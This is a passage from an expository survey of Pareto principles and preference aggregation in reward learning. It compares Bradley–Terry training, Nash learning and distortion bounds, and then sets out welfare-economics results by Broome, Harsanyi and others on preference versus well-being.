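Suppose instead that everyone in a second group gets 0.0127 less utility from a than from b. The win rate of a is again 49.7 per cent, so a rule that uses only win rates must rank the responses the same way for both groups. Weak Pareto over latent utilities requires the rule to rank b first for the second group, so it must also rank b first for the first group, where a gives the higher total utility. The same argument works for any win rate other than one half, because a group of identical people could have produced it. With two responses,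 a rule that uses only win rates and satisfies weak Pareto over latent utilities must therefore rank the response with the higher win rate first, even if the other gives the higher total utility.

The resulting loss can be any size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, consider a response that gives 70 per cent of people one extra unit of utility and takes a larger amount from the other 30 per cent. Its win rate stays above 51 per cent however much the minority loses. They also prove that, when the reward is linear and the differences between responses are normally distributed, Bradley–Terry training gives less weight to people whose choices are more predictable, who in this model are the people who care most.

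If people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, the response that wins more than half its comparisons also has the higher average utility. Aouad and colleagues therefore train the reward to agree with as many labels as possible, ignoring the size of the gaps. In a test on simulated people modelled on real ones, this reduced disagreement with the average preference from 12 to 8 per cent, even though the researchers didn't impose symmetry. The symmetry assumption fails in the three-person example, where one person gains a lot and two lose a little. Without some such assumption, a developer has to ask people for more than a single choice between two responses to learn which has the higher average utility.

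### How much utility training can lose

If training can't always maximise average utility, it may still come close. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the shortfall by distortion, a concept from social choice theory. They put each person's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and assume that she picks x over y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). A higher β means more consistent choices. At β = 5, someone with a utility of 1 for one response and 0 for another picks the better one 99.3 per cent of the time. The distortion of a training method is

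the highest average utility that any allowed policy achieves / the average utility of the trained policy,

in the worst case over all possible populations, with unlimited data. A distortion of 1 means that nothing is lost, and a distortion of 3 means that people might get only a third of what was possible.

Let D(β) = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)), which is about 1.08 at β = 1, 2.53 at β = 5 and 5.00 at β = 10. Gölz and colleagues proved the following bounds, first for policies that can diverge from the starting model without limit and then for policies that must stay within a fixed divergence of it.

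| Method | Free to move | Limited divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry training | At most D(β)²; at least about β when β is large | Can grow exponentially with β; no bound for some ways of choosing pairs |
| Nash learning | D(β), or about β/2 | D(β), or about β/2 |
| Any method, with one comparison per person | At least D(β) | At least D(β) |

No method can do better than D(β), because populations with different best responses can produce the same data. Take β = 5, and suppose that about 2.5 per cent of people have a utility of 1 for response a and 0 for every other response. The rest have a utility of 0 for a and 0.01 for every other response. Every win rate is then one half. The average utility of a is about 0.025, roughly two and a half times that of any other response, but the data don't distinguish a from the others, so when there are many responses, any method will almost always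 fail to pick it.

Nash learning matches this limit. Let ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β. For any two utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

σ(β(u − v)) − 1/2 ≤ β(u/4 − ℓv).

We can average this inequality over people and over the answers of two policies, taking u from the Nash policy and v from the allowed policy with the highest average utility. The Nash policy wins at least half the time against this best policy, so the left side averages zero or more. The Nash policy's average utility divided by 4 must therefore be at least ℓ times the best policy's average. The ratio of the best policy's average to the Nash policy's is then at most 1/(4ℓ), which equals D(β).

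Bradley–Terry training does much worse when the model can't move freely, because it may learn about two responses mainly by comparing each with a third. Here is a version of Gölz and colleagues' example with β = 10:

| Share of people | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.98% | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.02% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose nearly every comparison involves c. Most people almost always choose c over either alternative, so the tiny minority's votes are enough to give b a slightly higher win rate against c than a has. The reward then ranks b above a. If the starting model almost never writes c and the limit keeps it that way, the trained model is left with a and b, and training moves it almost entirely to b. The average utility is then 0.0002, whereas a would have given 0.1, 500 times as much. Nash learning compares a and b directly, and a wins about 73 per cent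 of the time.

The bounds for Nash learning also hold when developers penalize distance from the starting model instead of setting a fixed limit, but the trained policy is then compared only with policies that stay at least as close to that model. A policy can therefore have low distortion and still violate policy-level Pareto. In the example where Nash learning leaves the rejected answer at 71 per cent, no policy that stays as close to the starting model gives that answer less often, so the comparison shows no loss.

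Some groups can also do badly even when the average result is good. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, let the model answer differently depending on which groups a user belongs to, such as those implied by her settings. With enough data, their method achieves a distortion of at most D(β) for every group, even if the groups overlap. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite response that the model is free to give every time, that group's distortion approaches 1. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person, the worst-off group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under ordinary Nash learning.

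### What "welfare" means in these results

Latent utility isn't well-being, although these papers call its average or total "social welfare". Even as a measure of preference, it equates consistent choices with strong preferences. At β = 1, someone who picks her preferred response 95 times in 100 appears to have three times as much at stake as someone who picks his 73 times in 100. But she may just have read the two responses more carefully. The common scale from 0 to 1 is another assumption, which comparisons between two responses can't test.

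Low distortion also doesn't mean that people are better off. If everyone's favourite response is bad for them, a policy that always gives it has a distortion of 1 and satisfies every preference-based Pareto principle.

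## Pareto principles stated over well-being

A Pareto principle over well-being ranks one response above another if it is better for everyone, even when people prefer the other. Economists and philosophers have studied these principles for decades, usually to compare policies or ways of sharing resources. Many use "utility" for both preference and well-being, so it isn't always clear which one a result is about.

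### Broome's principle of personal good

The usual Pareto principle in economics starts from what people prefer and ends with what is good. As Howard Chang reports in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (2000), economists normally take a unanimous preference to guarantee higher social welfare. The philosopher John Broome rejects this principle. Broome (1991), in *Weighing goods*, calls it "an ill-begotten hybrid" because it links individual preferences to general good. He accepts two other links:

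- Individual preferences can determine what should come about. Broome calls this the democratic principle.
- Individual good can determine general good.

Suppose every member of a walking club votes for a steep route, although a valley route would be safer and more enjoyable for all of them. The club should perhaps take the steep route because its members chose it, but the valley route would still be better for them. Both claims can be true, since the first is about who decides and the second is about what is good. The hybrid principle implies that the steep route is better, which doesn't follow from either claim.

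The same distinction applies to rewards. A developer may treat the reward as a record of which response people have chosen for the model to give, in which case a preference-based Pareto principle works like the democratic principle. If the developer instead takes a higher reward to mean a better response, the principle also needs the premise that people prefer what is better for them.

In *Lessons from economics*, Broome states his own "principle of personal good", which links individual good to general good. It combines Pareto indifference and strong Pareto over well-being.

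In *Modern utilitarianism*, Broome explains how the hybrid became standard. Early utilitarians wanted to add up pleasure. In the early twentieth century, economists began to work with preferences instead, and assumed that an option is better for a person exactly when she prefers it. Many gave up on adding because preferences did not seem to allow comparisons between one person's gain and another's. They kept only the Pareto principle, which does not require such comparisons. Broome considers it a weak remnant because people are rarely unanimous.

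Some economists worry that separating a person's good from her preferences is paternalistic. Broome answers in the book's preface that his approach is only more general, because it also covers cases where preferences determine what is good for someone. Believing that the valley route is better for the walkers also doesn't commit anyone to forcing them to take it.

### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

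Weak Pareto, strong Pareto and Pareto indifference determine nothing when one person gains and another loses. But Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, showed that they become much more powerful when they also apply to gambles. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out the premises for a fixed group of people:

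- Each person's ranking of gambles satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
- The overall ranking of gambles satisfies them too.
- The overall ranking satisfies strong Pareto and Pareto indifference with respect to the individual rankings.

The axioms require a ranking to be complete and transitive. They also require that mixing the same third option into two gambles never changes their order, and that no outcome is so good or bad that even a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else. A ranking that satisfies them has a utility scale on which a gamble's value is the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities.

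According to the theorem, the overall ranking must follow a weighted sum of the individual utilities. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, prove it for an example in which two people, Ann and Bob, share out some fruit. For both of them a banana is best and a coconut worst, so these get utilities of 1 and 0. An apple is exactly as good for Ann as a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of a banana and a 40 per cent chance of a coconut, so her utility for an apple is 0.6. Bob's utility for a strawberry, worked out in the same way, is 0.5.

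Let V(x, y) be the overall value of an outcome that gives Ann utility x and Bob utility y, on a scale where V(0, 0) = 0 and V(1, 1) = 1. The proof has three steps.

1. Compare two coin tosses. In one, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives both of them coconuts. In the other, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Either way, Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. By Pareto indifference the tosses are equally good, so V(0.6, 0.5) = V(0.6, 0) + V(0, 0.5).
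2. Suppose Bob gets a coconut whatever happens. Replacing Ann's apple with her 60 per cent gamble makes no difference to how good things are for either of them, so V(0.6, 0) = 0.6 × V(1, 0). By the same reasoning, V(0, 0.5) = 0.5 × V(0, 1).
3. Call V(1, 0) Ann's weight and V(0, 1) Bob's weight. Then V(0.6, 0.5) = 0.6 × Ann's weight + 0.5 × Bob's weight.

The same steps work for any other pair of utilities. These steps require that any outcome for Ann can occur together with any outcome for Bob, an assumption Harsanyi left unstated in 1955. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that the theorem holds without this assumption, although the weights may then not be unique.

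Strong Pareto makes both weights positive. Giving Ann a banana instead of a coconut is better for her and no worse for Bob, so V(1, 0) must be greater than V(0, 0), which is zero. Under weak Pareto, one weight could be zero, because a ranking based only on Ann's preferences would still match any preference she shared with Bob. Harsanyi's 1955 version used only Pareto indifference, which also allows negative weights.

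### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't require the weights to be equal. A ranking that gives Ann a weight of 0.9 and Bob a weight of 0.1 satisfies every premise. Equal weights wouldn't necessarily mean equal treatment either, because each person's scale runs from her own worst outcome to her own best. If a banana would transform Ann's life and only please Bob, equal weights would treat the two gains as equal.

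For the same reason, the theorem doesn't show who gains more. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk hold that it neither presupposes nor implies comparisons between people. According to them, Broome argued that it presupposes such comparisons, while Richard Jeffrey claimed that it implies them. The weights come from the overall ranking, so anyone who wants them to reflect the size of people's gains has to build that into the ranking.

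Gustafsson and Kowalczyk do this with a principle of impartiality, which requires that two outcomes be equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. The principle makes sense only if levels of well-being are comparable. Together with Harsanyi's premises, it implies that the same utility function applies to everyone, apart from constants that don't affect comparisons. Harsanyi also argued separately for equal treatment by imagining a person who chooses between societies without knowing whose place she will take, with an equal chance of being anyone.

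The proof works for both preferences and well-being. Harsanyi wrote about individual and social preferences, whereas Greaves and Broome interpret the rankings as what is better for each person and what is better overall. The two readings have different requirements when people's preferences differ from what is good for them. The preference reading requires people's actual preferences between gambles to satisfy the axioms, which they often don't. On the well-being reading, the axioms are claims about what is good for people, whatever they choose. Combining individual preferences with overall good would again produce Broome's hybrid.

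Aouad and colleagues cite Harsanyi's theorem to justify average latent utility as the target of reward learning. But latent utility comes from how consistently people choose between responses, while Harsanyi's utility comes from how they rank gambles, and the two scales need not match. Even if they did, the theorem would support a weighted sum, so the equal weights in an average would need a separate argument.

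### Is the sum a sum of well-being?

Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that Harsanyi's theorem doesn't establish utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the most total well-being. The theorem's utilities describe how gambles rank and need not be proportional to well-being. Broome quotes a similar 1951 warning from Kenneth Arrow that using such utilities to distribute income would make the distribution depend on "the tastes of individuals for gambling".

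Suppose that well-being has a scale of its own and that everyone's utility is its square root. A gamble with an even chance of 10 units of well-being or none has an expected utility of √10/2 ≈ 1.58, the same as 2.5 units for certain, although the gamble gives 5 units on average. Under the theorem with equal weights, an outcome that gives Ann 10 units and Bob none has a total utility of √10 ≈ 3.16, the same as an outcome that gives each of them 2.5. In this ranking, inequality between two people is just as bad as risk to one person.

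This curve leads to prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off the recipient is, whereas a straight line leads to utilitarianism. To get from his theorem to utilitarianism, Harsanyi needed what Broome calls Bernoulli's hypothesis, that a gamble is exactly as good for a person as the average well-being it offers. This seems implausible at first, because it implies that an even chance of doubling or losing all one's well-being is no worse than keeping what one has.

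Broome defends utility as a measure of well-being by appealing to what a quantity of well-being is. One loss is plausibly greater than another if it counts for more when we weigh the two. If a sure outcome is better than an even gamble between something better and something worse, we could conclude that the possible loss is larger than the possible gain. Broome admits that this argument is weak by itself, since the gamble might be worse because risk is bad. But Harsanyi's theorem implies that the same utilities also determine how one person's gains weigh against another's. A scale that determines both how we weigh gains and losses in gambles and how we weigh them between people has a better claim to measure well-being. Prioritarians can reject this scale, but they then need another way to measure well-being.

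Greaves argues that the dispute is largely about words. In her view, people who wrote about well-being before expected utility theory hadn't settled which numerical scale they meant, so Harsanyi could choose one without changing the subject. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk compare this to knowing that one box is larger than another when "twice as large" could refer to height or volume. This reply is strongest if our ordinary idea of well-being only lets us rank lives. If we can also judge directly that one improvement is twice as large as another, the objection from Sen and Weymark still has force.

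Other critics reject the premises. In one of the proof's coin tosses, Ann and Bob always do equally well or equally badly, and in the other, one of them always does better. Anyone who thinks equality matters in itself may consider the first toss better, even though each person's prospects are the same in both. That means rejecting Pareto indifference for gambles, though not necessarily for outcomes that are certain. Peter Diamond instead rejected expected utility theory for the overall ranking. If Ann and Bob have equal claims to a single prize, tossing a coin for it seems fairer than giving it to Ann. But if it is equally good for Ann or Bob to get the prize, the theory implies that the coin toss is exactly as good as giving it to Ann.

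### When well-being alone determines the ranking

Harsanyi's theorem relies on gambles. The welfarism theorem doesn't, and it reaches a more general conclusion: the ranking must depend only on how well off each person is. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2002), in *In Defense of Welfarism*, prove it for a rule that ranks at least three options for a fixed group of people. The rule may initially use any information, such as whether someone works hard or whether the press is free. It must meet three conditions:

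- *Unlimited domain*: the rule gives a ranking for every possible combination of well-being and other facts.
- *Pareto indifference*: if everyone is equally well off with two options, they rank equal.
- *Binary independence*: the order of two options depends only on well-being and other facts under those two options.

To see how the proof works, suppose a government must choose between keeping a promise (x) and breaking it (y). The table adds two more options, z and w, and gives two people's well-being under each.

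| Case | x | y | z | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 5), kept | (4, 7), broken | (5, 5), broken | (4, 7), kept |
| 2 | (5, 5), broken | (4, 7), kept | (5, 5), broken | (4, 7), kept |

In both cases, Pareto indifference makes x tie with z and y tie with w, so x ranks above y exactly when z ranks above w. Nothing about z and w changes between the cases, so binary independence keeps their order the same. The order of x and y must then be the same in both cases, even though the promise has moved from one to the other. Binary independence also means that adding z and w did not affect the order of x and y. Blackorby and colleagues give a longer version that needs only three options.

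The theorem relies mainly on Pareto indifference and needs neither weak nor strong Pareto. Someone who thinks that keeping promises matters in itself would reject Pareto indifference and rank x above z in the first case. Blackorby and colleagues defend the principle with Robert Goodin's idea that if one option is better than another, it must be better for at least one person. Otherwise, they argue, a rule could recommend "empty gestures" that help nobody and may harm people. Goodin's idea implies Pareto indifference, because if everyone is equally well off with two options, neither can be better.

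Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2004) state in *Multi-Profile Welfarism* that their version of Pareto indifference is about well-being, and that it matches the usual version over preferences only if well-being and preferences rank options the same way. The algebra would also work with numbers that represent preferences, but well-being would then be one of the "other facts" that the ranking must ignore. Two medicines would have to rank equal if everyone were indifferent between them, even if one made everybody ill. This is why Blackorby and colleagues insist on a broad account of well-being that includes health, freedom and relationships, and that doesn't simply accept what badly informed or downtrodden people say they want.

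### Five rules compared

The welfarism theorem doesn't determine how to trade one person's well-being against another's, and social welfare functions differ on this even when there are only two people. The table shows five such functions. The prioritarian rule here adds up the square roots of people's well-being, but other curves that flatten out as well-being rises would also qualify. The Nash product multiplies people's well-being together. Maximin ranks outcomes only by the well-being of the worst-off person. Leximin does the same but breaks ties by comparing the second worst off, then the third, and so on.

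| Well-being of two people | Total | Sum of square roots | Nash product | Maximin | Place under leximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 5) | 6 | 3.24 | 5 | 1 | 4th |
| (1, 9) | 10 | 4.00 | 9 | 1 | 3rd |
| (2, 7) | 9 | 4.06 | 14 | 2 | 2nd |
| (3, 4) | 7 | 3.73 | 12 | 3 | 1st |

The rules do not all give the same ranking. The total puts (1, 9) first. The sum of square roots puts (2, 7) first, just ahead of (1, 9), because the worse-off person's gain of one unit outweighs the other person's loss of two. The Nash product also puts (2, 7) first, but it ranks (3, 4) above (1, 9). Maximin and leximin put (3, 4) first.

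All five satisfy Pareto indifference, because they depend only on well-being. Maximin also satisfies weak Pareto. If everyone is better off with a than with b, the person who is worst off with a has even less with b, so the minimum with b is lower than the minimum with a. But maximin violates strong Pareto. Moving from (1, 5) to (1, 9) helps one person and harms nobody, yet maximin treats the two outcomes as equally good because both have a minimum of 1.

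Leximin breaks this tie in favour of (1, 9), because the better-off person has 9 instead of 5. It always satisfies strong Pareto, and therefore weak Pareto. Suppose nobody is worse off in a than in b, and somebody is better off. If each outcome's levels are listed from lowest to highest, each level in a's list is at least as high as the level in the same position in b's, and at least one is higher. The first difference between the lists therefore favours a.

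The total and the sum of square roots satisfy strong Pareto because they rise whenever someone gains and nobody loses. The Nash product satisfies it only if everyone's well-being is positive. If one person's well-being is zero, the product stays at zero when another person gains, as in the move from (0, 5) to (0, 9). If well-being can be negative, the product can even violate weak Pareto. Both people are better off at (−1, −1) than at (−2, −2), but the product falls from 4 to 1. Negative numbers also have no real square roots, but a prioritarian can use a different function, such as 1 − e^(−x).

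The rules also differ in how they treat equality. Economists often use the Pigou–Dalton condition, under which transferring well-being from a better-off person to a worse-off one improves the outcome, provided the transfer doesn't reverse their positions. Such transfers leave the total unchanged. Leximin and the prioritarian rule always rank the outcome higher after the transfer, and so does the Nash product when all levels are positive. Maximin ranks it higher only if the transfer raises the lowest level, so it ranks (1, 5, 9) and (1, 7, 7) as equally good.

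Some rules that value equality let the comparison between two people depend on a third person whom the choice doesn't affect. Broome gives the example of multiplying well-being for each pair of people and adding the products. With two people, this is the Nash product. With three, this rule ranks (3, 3, 1) above (1, 6, 1), by 15 to 13, but (3, 3, 4) below (1, 6, 4), by 33 to 34. The ordinary Nash product ranks the distribution with two 3s higher in both cases. The Nash product behaves like a prioritarian rule, because ranking by a product of positive numbers is the same as ranking by the sum of their logarithms.

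Harsanyi's premises exclude Broome's pairwise rule, because a weighted sum of utilities makes the third person irrelevant. They also exclude maximin, which violates strong Pareto. If well-being can vary continuously, they exclude leximin too, because no sum of utilities can give the worst off absolute priority. The premises still allow the total, the sum of square roots or the logarithmic form of the Nash product, depending on how utility relates to well-being.

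Preferences alone don't supply enough information for any of the five rules. Even preferences between gambles don't fix the unit or zero point of each person's scale. If we triple the first person's numbers in the table, (2, 7) overtakes (1, 9) on the total, by 13 to 12. Tripling doesn't change the order of the products, but adding 10 to the first person's original numbers puts (1, 9) ahead of (2, 7), by 99 to 84. Changes of unit can also alter who counts as worst off. Strong Pareto still ranks (1, 9) above (1, 5) after any such change of unit or zero point, because the second person remains better off with (1, 9) and the first person remains equally well off with either.

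### Fairness and unanimous preference

Many people think a good policy should do more than make people well off, for example by making punishments fit crimes or rewards reflect merit. Kaplow and Shavell (2001), in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, argue that giving such aims independent weight must sometimes mean choosing a policy that is worse for everyone.

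Suppose that a method scores policies by adding up two people's utilities, with a bonus of 1 if punishments fit crimes. Two policies both give utilities of (5, 5), but only one has fitting punishments, so it scores 11 and the other scores 10. If the other policy also gave each person a little more of some good that both want, their utilities would rise to 5.2. Both people would then strictly prefer it to the policy with fitting punishments, but it would score only 10.4.

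The general proof works the same way. If a method uses anything besides utilities, it must rank some policy x above another policy y that gives everyone the same utility as x. Adding to y a small amount of a good that everyone wants makes everyone prefer the improved y to x. But if the method responds continuously to that good, it still ranks x higher when the addition is small enough, which violates weak Pareto. Weak Pareto and continuity therefore imply Pareto indifference.

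Without continuity, a method could rank policies by total utility and use fairness only to break exact ties. It would satisfy weak and strong Pareto, because any policy that helps someone and harms nobody has a higher total, but it would violate Pareto indifference. This small role for fairness won't satisfy most of its defenders, who want fairness to outweigh at least small gains in utility.

Marc Fleurbaey, Bertil Tungodden and Howard Chang objected in 2003 that the result doesn't establish welfarism in the full sense used in social choice theory, which also requires the same ranking of utilities in every society. Establishing that requires further premises, such as those of the welfarism theorem. Kaplow and Shavell (2004), in a reply with the same title, accept this but consider it irrelevant to their purpose, because the principles of fairness they criticise already use information other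 than utility within a single society.

The meaning of "utility" matters more here. In their reply, Kaplow and Shavell describe the violation as all individuals strictly preferring the lower-ranked option. If utility represents preference, then a method that ranks policies by well-being is itself "non-welfarist" whenever preference and well-being differ. Suppose that everyone is indifferent between two diets, but one is healthier for all of them. A method that continuously weighs health can still rank the healthier diet higher when a small treat is added to the other, even though everyone then prefers the diet with the treat. In that case the theorem counts against the use of well-being. It supports well-being over fairness only if utility measures well-being throughout, and the Pareto principle is then Broome's kind, which concerns well-being rather than preference.

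In *Pareto versus Welfare*, Hockett (2008) argues against inferring from Pareto principles that outcomes should be evaluated by preferences alone. Combining preferences requires deciding whose preferences count and how to weigh them. Hockett argues that these decisions need a standard of fairness that applies to people whatever they prefer. Without such a standard, the social welfare function is indeterminate. Hockett thinks a complete evaluation should include the standard among the things that make an outcome better. The function then depends on more than preferences, so it conflicts with the Pareto principles over preferences.

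The charge of indeterminacy is convincing. The Pareto principles don't determine whether to use the total or leximin, or whose views a reward should reflect. The charge of contradiction is weaker. A person can choose leximin because she thinks it fair without making fairness an input to the rule, which still uses only each person's well-being.

Hockett's remedy resembles Broome's. He wants to start with a standard for what makes people better off and use the same standard to decide who is worse off. Someone who counts better health as a gain but any unwelcome change as a loss is using two standards, and might reject a treatment that improves everyone's health because one patient dislikes its taste.

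## Cases in which unanimous preference and well-being disagree

If everyone prefers one response but would be better off with another, a developer can't respect both their preferences and their well-being. How much weight the preferences deserve depends on why people prefer the response that is worse for them.

### When the two principles conflict

Suppose everyone strictly prefers response a to response b, but everyone is better off with b. Weak Pareto over preferences requires a to rank above b, while weak Pareto over well-being requires b to rank above a. No reward can satisfy both principles, and a reward that gives a and b equal scores violates both.

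Unanimous preference and well-being can't disagree about a and b if each person prefers whichever is better for her and is indifferent if they are equally good. A ranking of the pair then satisfies the preference version of weak Pareto exactly when it satisfies the well-being version, and the same holds for strong Pareto and Pareto indifference.

One person whose preference matches her good is enough to prevent a direct conflict on a pair. But the two principles can still conflict across several pairs. Suppose two people rank four responses, best first:

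| | By preference | By well-being |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | a, b, c, d | b, c, d, a |
| Person 2 | c, d, a, b | d, a, b, c |

Suppose two people both prefer a to b and c to d, but both are better off with b than with c, and with d than with a. To satisfy both Pareto principles, a ranking would have to put a above b, b above c, c above d, and d above a, which is impossible. Yet on each of these four pairs, at least one person prefers the option that is better for her.

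In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) calls the well-being version the "principle of compatible welfare" and thinks much of the preference version's appeal comes from this principle. He offers his own smoking as a counterexample to economists who equate preference with well-being. He says he prefers to keep smoking, although stopping would be better for him on the whole, even with the frustration it would cause.

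Daniel Hausman has proposed conditions under which choices are good evidence of well-being. Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, lists three: the person has true beliefs about her options, she is a competent judge of what is good for her, and she is choosing for her own benefit. The first condition fails when someone drinks poison because she thinks it is water. The second fails when distress distorts someone's view of what would help her, and the third fails when someone gives her lunch to a hungrier stranger.

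### Shared mistakes and bad luck

The simplest conflicts come from false beliefs. Suppose every annotator prefers an answer that recommends a herbal remedy to one that recommends rest, because they all think the remedy is harmless, but it damages the liver. Weak Pareto over preferences ranks the first answer higher, although everyone who follows it will be worse off. Cibinel (2024), in *Welfare and autonomy under risk*, notes that many people would allow an exception to the preference principle here, though a staunch opponent of paternalism might not. A developer could instead ask what people would prefer if they knew the facts. This would remove the conflict, but the developer would have to know the facts too.

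A choice can also turn out badly even if nobody made a mistake. Suppose a family goes on a picnic because a reliable forecast puts the chance of rain at 5 per cent, and then it rains. Everyone preferred the picnic, but everyone would have been better off at home. The picnic offered each person more expected well-being *ex ante* (before the outcome was known), so preference and well-being agreed at that point. They disagreed only *ex post* (after the outcome was known). A developer who judges answers by how users fared after following them therefore needs many cases, because a single bad outcome may be bad luck.

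Even with accurate probabilities, the two points of view can favour different options. In *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) imagine two children, Adam and Bill, who will go blind unless a stranger gives both of them one of two medicines. The first leaves both with a considerable visual impairment. The second leaves one child with perfect sight and the other with a severe impairment, and either child is equally likely to get the better result.

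| Medicine | If Adam is lucky (Adam, Bill) | If Bill is lucky (Adam, Bill) | Expected well-being of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (0.8, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.8) | 0.8 |
| Second | (1, 0.65) | (0.65, 1) | 0.825 |

The second medicine is better for each child ex ante. But suppose the stranger cares enough about the worse-off child that she would choose the first medicine if she knew which child would be unlucky, whichever child that was. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue that if she knows she would choose the first medicine with full information, she should choose it now, even though the second gives each child better prospects.

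The argument depends on quite a strong concern for the worse off. The second medicine has the higher total, 1.65 to 1.6, and the higher Nash product, 0.65 to 0.64. Among the five rules in the previous section, only maximin and leximin rank the first medicine higher. A similar question arose in 2009, when a US task force considered routine mammograms for women in their forties. It judged that screening had slightly lower expected value for each woman than not screening and recommended against it, although screening would have helped some of those who ended up worst off.

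Cibinel shows that a ranking based only on well-being must sometimes override a unanimous preference, even if everyone is rational, informed and self-interested. In one example, a policy gives 10 units of well-being to one of two people, chosen at random with equal chances, and 0 to the other. A second policy gives each person 5 units for certain. Each person's expected well-being is 5 units under both policies. Two people who like risk would both prefer the first policy, and two who dislike it would both prefer the second. A ranking based only on well-being must rank the policies the same way for both pairs, so it can't match both preferences.

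An impartial ranking of outcomes treats (10, 0) and (0, 10) as equally good. If it places them above (5, 5), the first policy has the better outcome whatever happens, so the ranking overrides the cautious pair's preference for the second policy. If it doesn't, the first policy never has the better outcome, so the ranking overrides the risk-seeking pair's preference for the first. A ranking could respect both pairs' preferences only if it let people's attitudes to risk affect how good an outcome is, even when everyone's well-being is the same.

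### Agreement for opposite reasons

People can also agree because their beliefs contradict each other. Suppose a chatbot suggests that two football fans, Nora and Sam, bet on a match that can't end in a draw. Nora is 90 per cent sure that her team will win, and Sam is 90 per cent sure that it will lose. Winning the bet would raise either fan's well-being by 10 units, while losing it would lower it by 20. Each of them expects to gain

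0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 units.

Both prefer to bet, yet their total well-being falls by 10 whichever team wins. If the true probability that Nora's team wins is p, the expected gains are:

- Nora: 10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20
- Sam: 10(1 − p) − 20p = 10 − 30p

Nora has an expected gain only if p is above 2/3, and Sam only if p is below 1/3, so no value of p gives both an expected gain. If the teams are evenly matched, each has an expected loss of 5 units. Weak Pareto over preferences then ranks the bet above not betting, while weak Pareto over expected well-being ranks it below. After the match, one of them has gained and the other has lost, so neither weak nor strong Pareto over final well-being ranks betting against not betting.

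Mongin uses the term "spurious unanimity" for cases where people share a preference but have conflicting reasons for it. In his main example, everyone in a small traditional country wants a bridge to its rich neighbour. Some hope the bridge will end the traditional way of life, and the rest expect it to add a little convenience and leave that way of life intact. Mongin argues that a preference isn't itself a reason for anyone else to rank one option above another, so an outside observer has to look at people's reasons. Here the reasons conflict, and the observer can't use the agreement to choose between them.

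Mongin extends the argument to cases without uncertainty. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will end the old way of life and make poor people's lives easier. One group wants only the first effect and the other wants only the second, but both favor the bridge because each thinks the effect it wants outweighs the one it doesn't.

This extension is less convincing. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) describes two people who swap an apple for a banana because one prefers apples and the other bananas. Their reasons differ, but both can be right about what is good for them. In a bet like Nora and Sam's, at least one person must be wrong about the odds.

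### Limiting which agreements count

Spurious unanimity also makes it hard to combine people's beliefs and values into a single ranking. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs*, studied groups that combine their members' probabilities and utilities separately and then maximise expected utility. They proved that if such a group adopts every belief its members share and always respects their unanimous preferences, its beliefs must be those of one member.

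Mongin describes a related theorem about individuals and an observer who all maximise expected utility. If the individuals differ enough in their beliefs and values, an observer who satisfies weak Pareto must have the same probabilities or utilities as one of them, and no observer can satisfy strong Pareto.

Suppose the observer adds up Nora's and Sam's well-being, giving each some weight, and assigns probability q to a win for Nora's team. In some bets, nearly everything at stake is Nora's, and Sam gets a tiny gain whatever happens. Sam favours all of these bets, so the observer must accept each one that Nora accepts, which requires q = 0.9. Likewise, bets in which nearly everything at stake is Sam's require q = 0.1. The observer can't use both probabilities, so one person must get no weight. Harsanyi's theorem avoids this problem because it assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities.

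In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) respond by weakening the Pareto principle. Their condition applies only to options for which everyone agrees on the probability of every outcome. If everyone is indifferent between two such options, society must be indifferent too. They prove that this condition holds exactly when society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities and its probabilities are a weighted sum of individual probabilities, with the probability weights adding up to one. With equal weights, society would put the chance that Nora's team wins at one half and reject the bet.

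Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler later proposed a restriction that preserves more agreements. Everyone affected by the choice must prefer the same option, and there must be some single belief under which they would all still prefer it. Nora and Sam's bet does not meet both conditions.

An investment can pass this test even if the parties disagree about the odds. In one of the paper's examples, Agnes thinks her start-up has a 90 per cent chance of success, and Barry thinks it has a 30 per cent chance. Agnes doesn't want to risk her own money, so Barry puts up $1 million in return for half of a possible $10 million profit. Barry gains on average if the chance of success is above one in six, and Agnes is glad to share the risk, so there are many beliefs about the odds that they could share and both still want the deal.

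A developer could apply this test without knowing what anyone believes, but would need to know how each outcome affects each person. Labels alone don't contain that information. If Nora and Sam both choose the answer that suggests a bet, their labels are identical to those of two people who agree about the odds.

The test doesn't catch errors that everyone shares. The herbal remedy passes because everyone would prefer it if it were harmless. *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs* addresses this by restricting unanimity to beliefs that society can consider reasonable, which requires someone to decide which beliefs those are.

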